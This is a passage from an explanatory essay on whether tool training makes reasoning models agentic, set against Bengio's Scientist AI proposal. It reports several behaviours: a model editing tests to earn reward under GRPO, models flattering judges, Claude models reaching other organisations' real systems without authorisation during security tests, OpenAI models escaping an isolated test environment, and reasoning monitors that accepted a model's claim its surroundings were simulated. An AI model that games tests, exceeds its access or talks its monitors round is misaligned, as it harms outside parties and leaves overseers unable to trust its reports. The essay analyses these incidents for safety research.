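These precautions matter because GRPO can strongly reinforce a rare success. Suppose a task is too hard for the model, and 15 of 16 attempts fail honestly. In the remaining attempt, the model edits the test and earns a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.0625, so only the dishonest attempt gets a positive advantage, +0.94, while each honest one gets −0.06. This is more likely on harder tasks because fewer honest attempts succeed.

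Models can also learn to cheat in text-only training, as the confident proofs showed. Training with tools gives them more ways to cheat, and these are more worrying outside training. A model that has learned to flatter a judge may write misleading answers, but one that has learned to alter tests or look for hidden files has practised getting around the controls on a computer system.

#### Reaching outside systems

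A model with tools can also affect people who have nothing to do with its task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during security tests that an outside partner had built. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it.

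Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems around them were real, and that they continued with their tasks even when doing so could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond those tasks, worked with other agents or tried to avoid oversight.

In these incidents, a model that was trying only to finish its exercise still did harm, because it had the means to cause harm and used bad reasoning to justify continuing. The incidents therefore do not fit the idea of an AI with a secret plan. A text-only system could reason just as badly, but the immediate result would be a bad answer.

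In other cases from the same summer, models gained access in different ways. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

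None of this shows that training with tools made the models reckless. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. It found examples in records of RL training, but these did not become more common as training went on, and adding training environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the problem. A model trained only on text might have acted the same way in the same tests. The incidents are much stronger evidence that giving a model access is dangerous than that training it to use tools is.

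The incidents also bear on Scientist AI's plan to have one component check another. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read the models' reasoning would have detected the incidents. One new set of monitors would have missed the most serious case because they too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Scientist AI's estimator is supposed to judge the generator's arguments on the evidence, and the monitors' failure shows how hard it is to build a checker that does so reliably.

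### Why current models do not settle the question

Current frontier models are poor examples of non-agentic reasoners. OpenAI has trained its reasoning models to use tools since o1, and the released version of DeepSeek-V4 combines the skills of specialist models for maths and agent tasks. Anyone who argues that such a model is safe because it is "only" a reasoning model is mistaken about its training.

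The way laboratories train their models is weak support for the further claim that nobody can build a strong reasoner without agency, because Gwern's argument about cost explains the same facts. Customers pay for repaired software and completed research as well as for advice, so a company has good reason to add agent training even if that training does nothing for reasoning. DeepSeek made V3.2 its main product because it was cheaper to run than Speciale, although Speciale reasoned better in text.

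Either of two findings would support the stronger claim. The first is that text-only training stops improving models at a level that tool-trained models pass, even when both have had the same amount of compute and take the same tests without tools. The second is that text-only models reliably develop aims that carry over from one answer to the next. Speciale is some evidence against the first, at least for competition problems. DeepSeek's experience with learned judges shows a weakness that could lead to the second, but DeepSeek only observed models exploiting the grader they were trained on.

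A developer who did build such a reasoner would still have to control how people used it. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that someone could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, following its answer, and reporting back the result. Switching off tool calls does not prevent this. While DeepSeek's temporary service was running, a developer could have written a short program that ran the commands in Speciale's answers and added the results to the next prompt.
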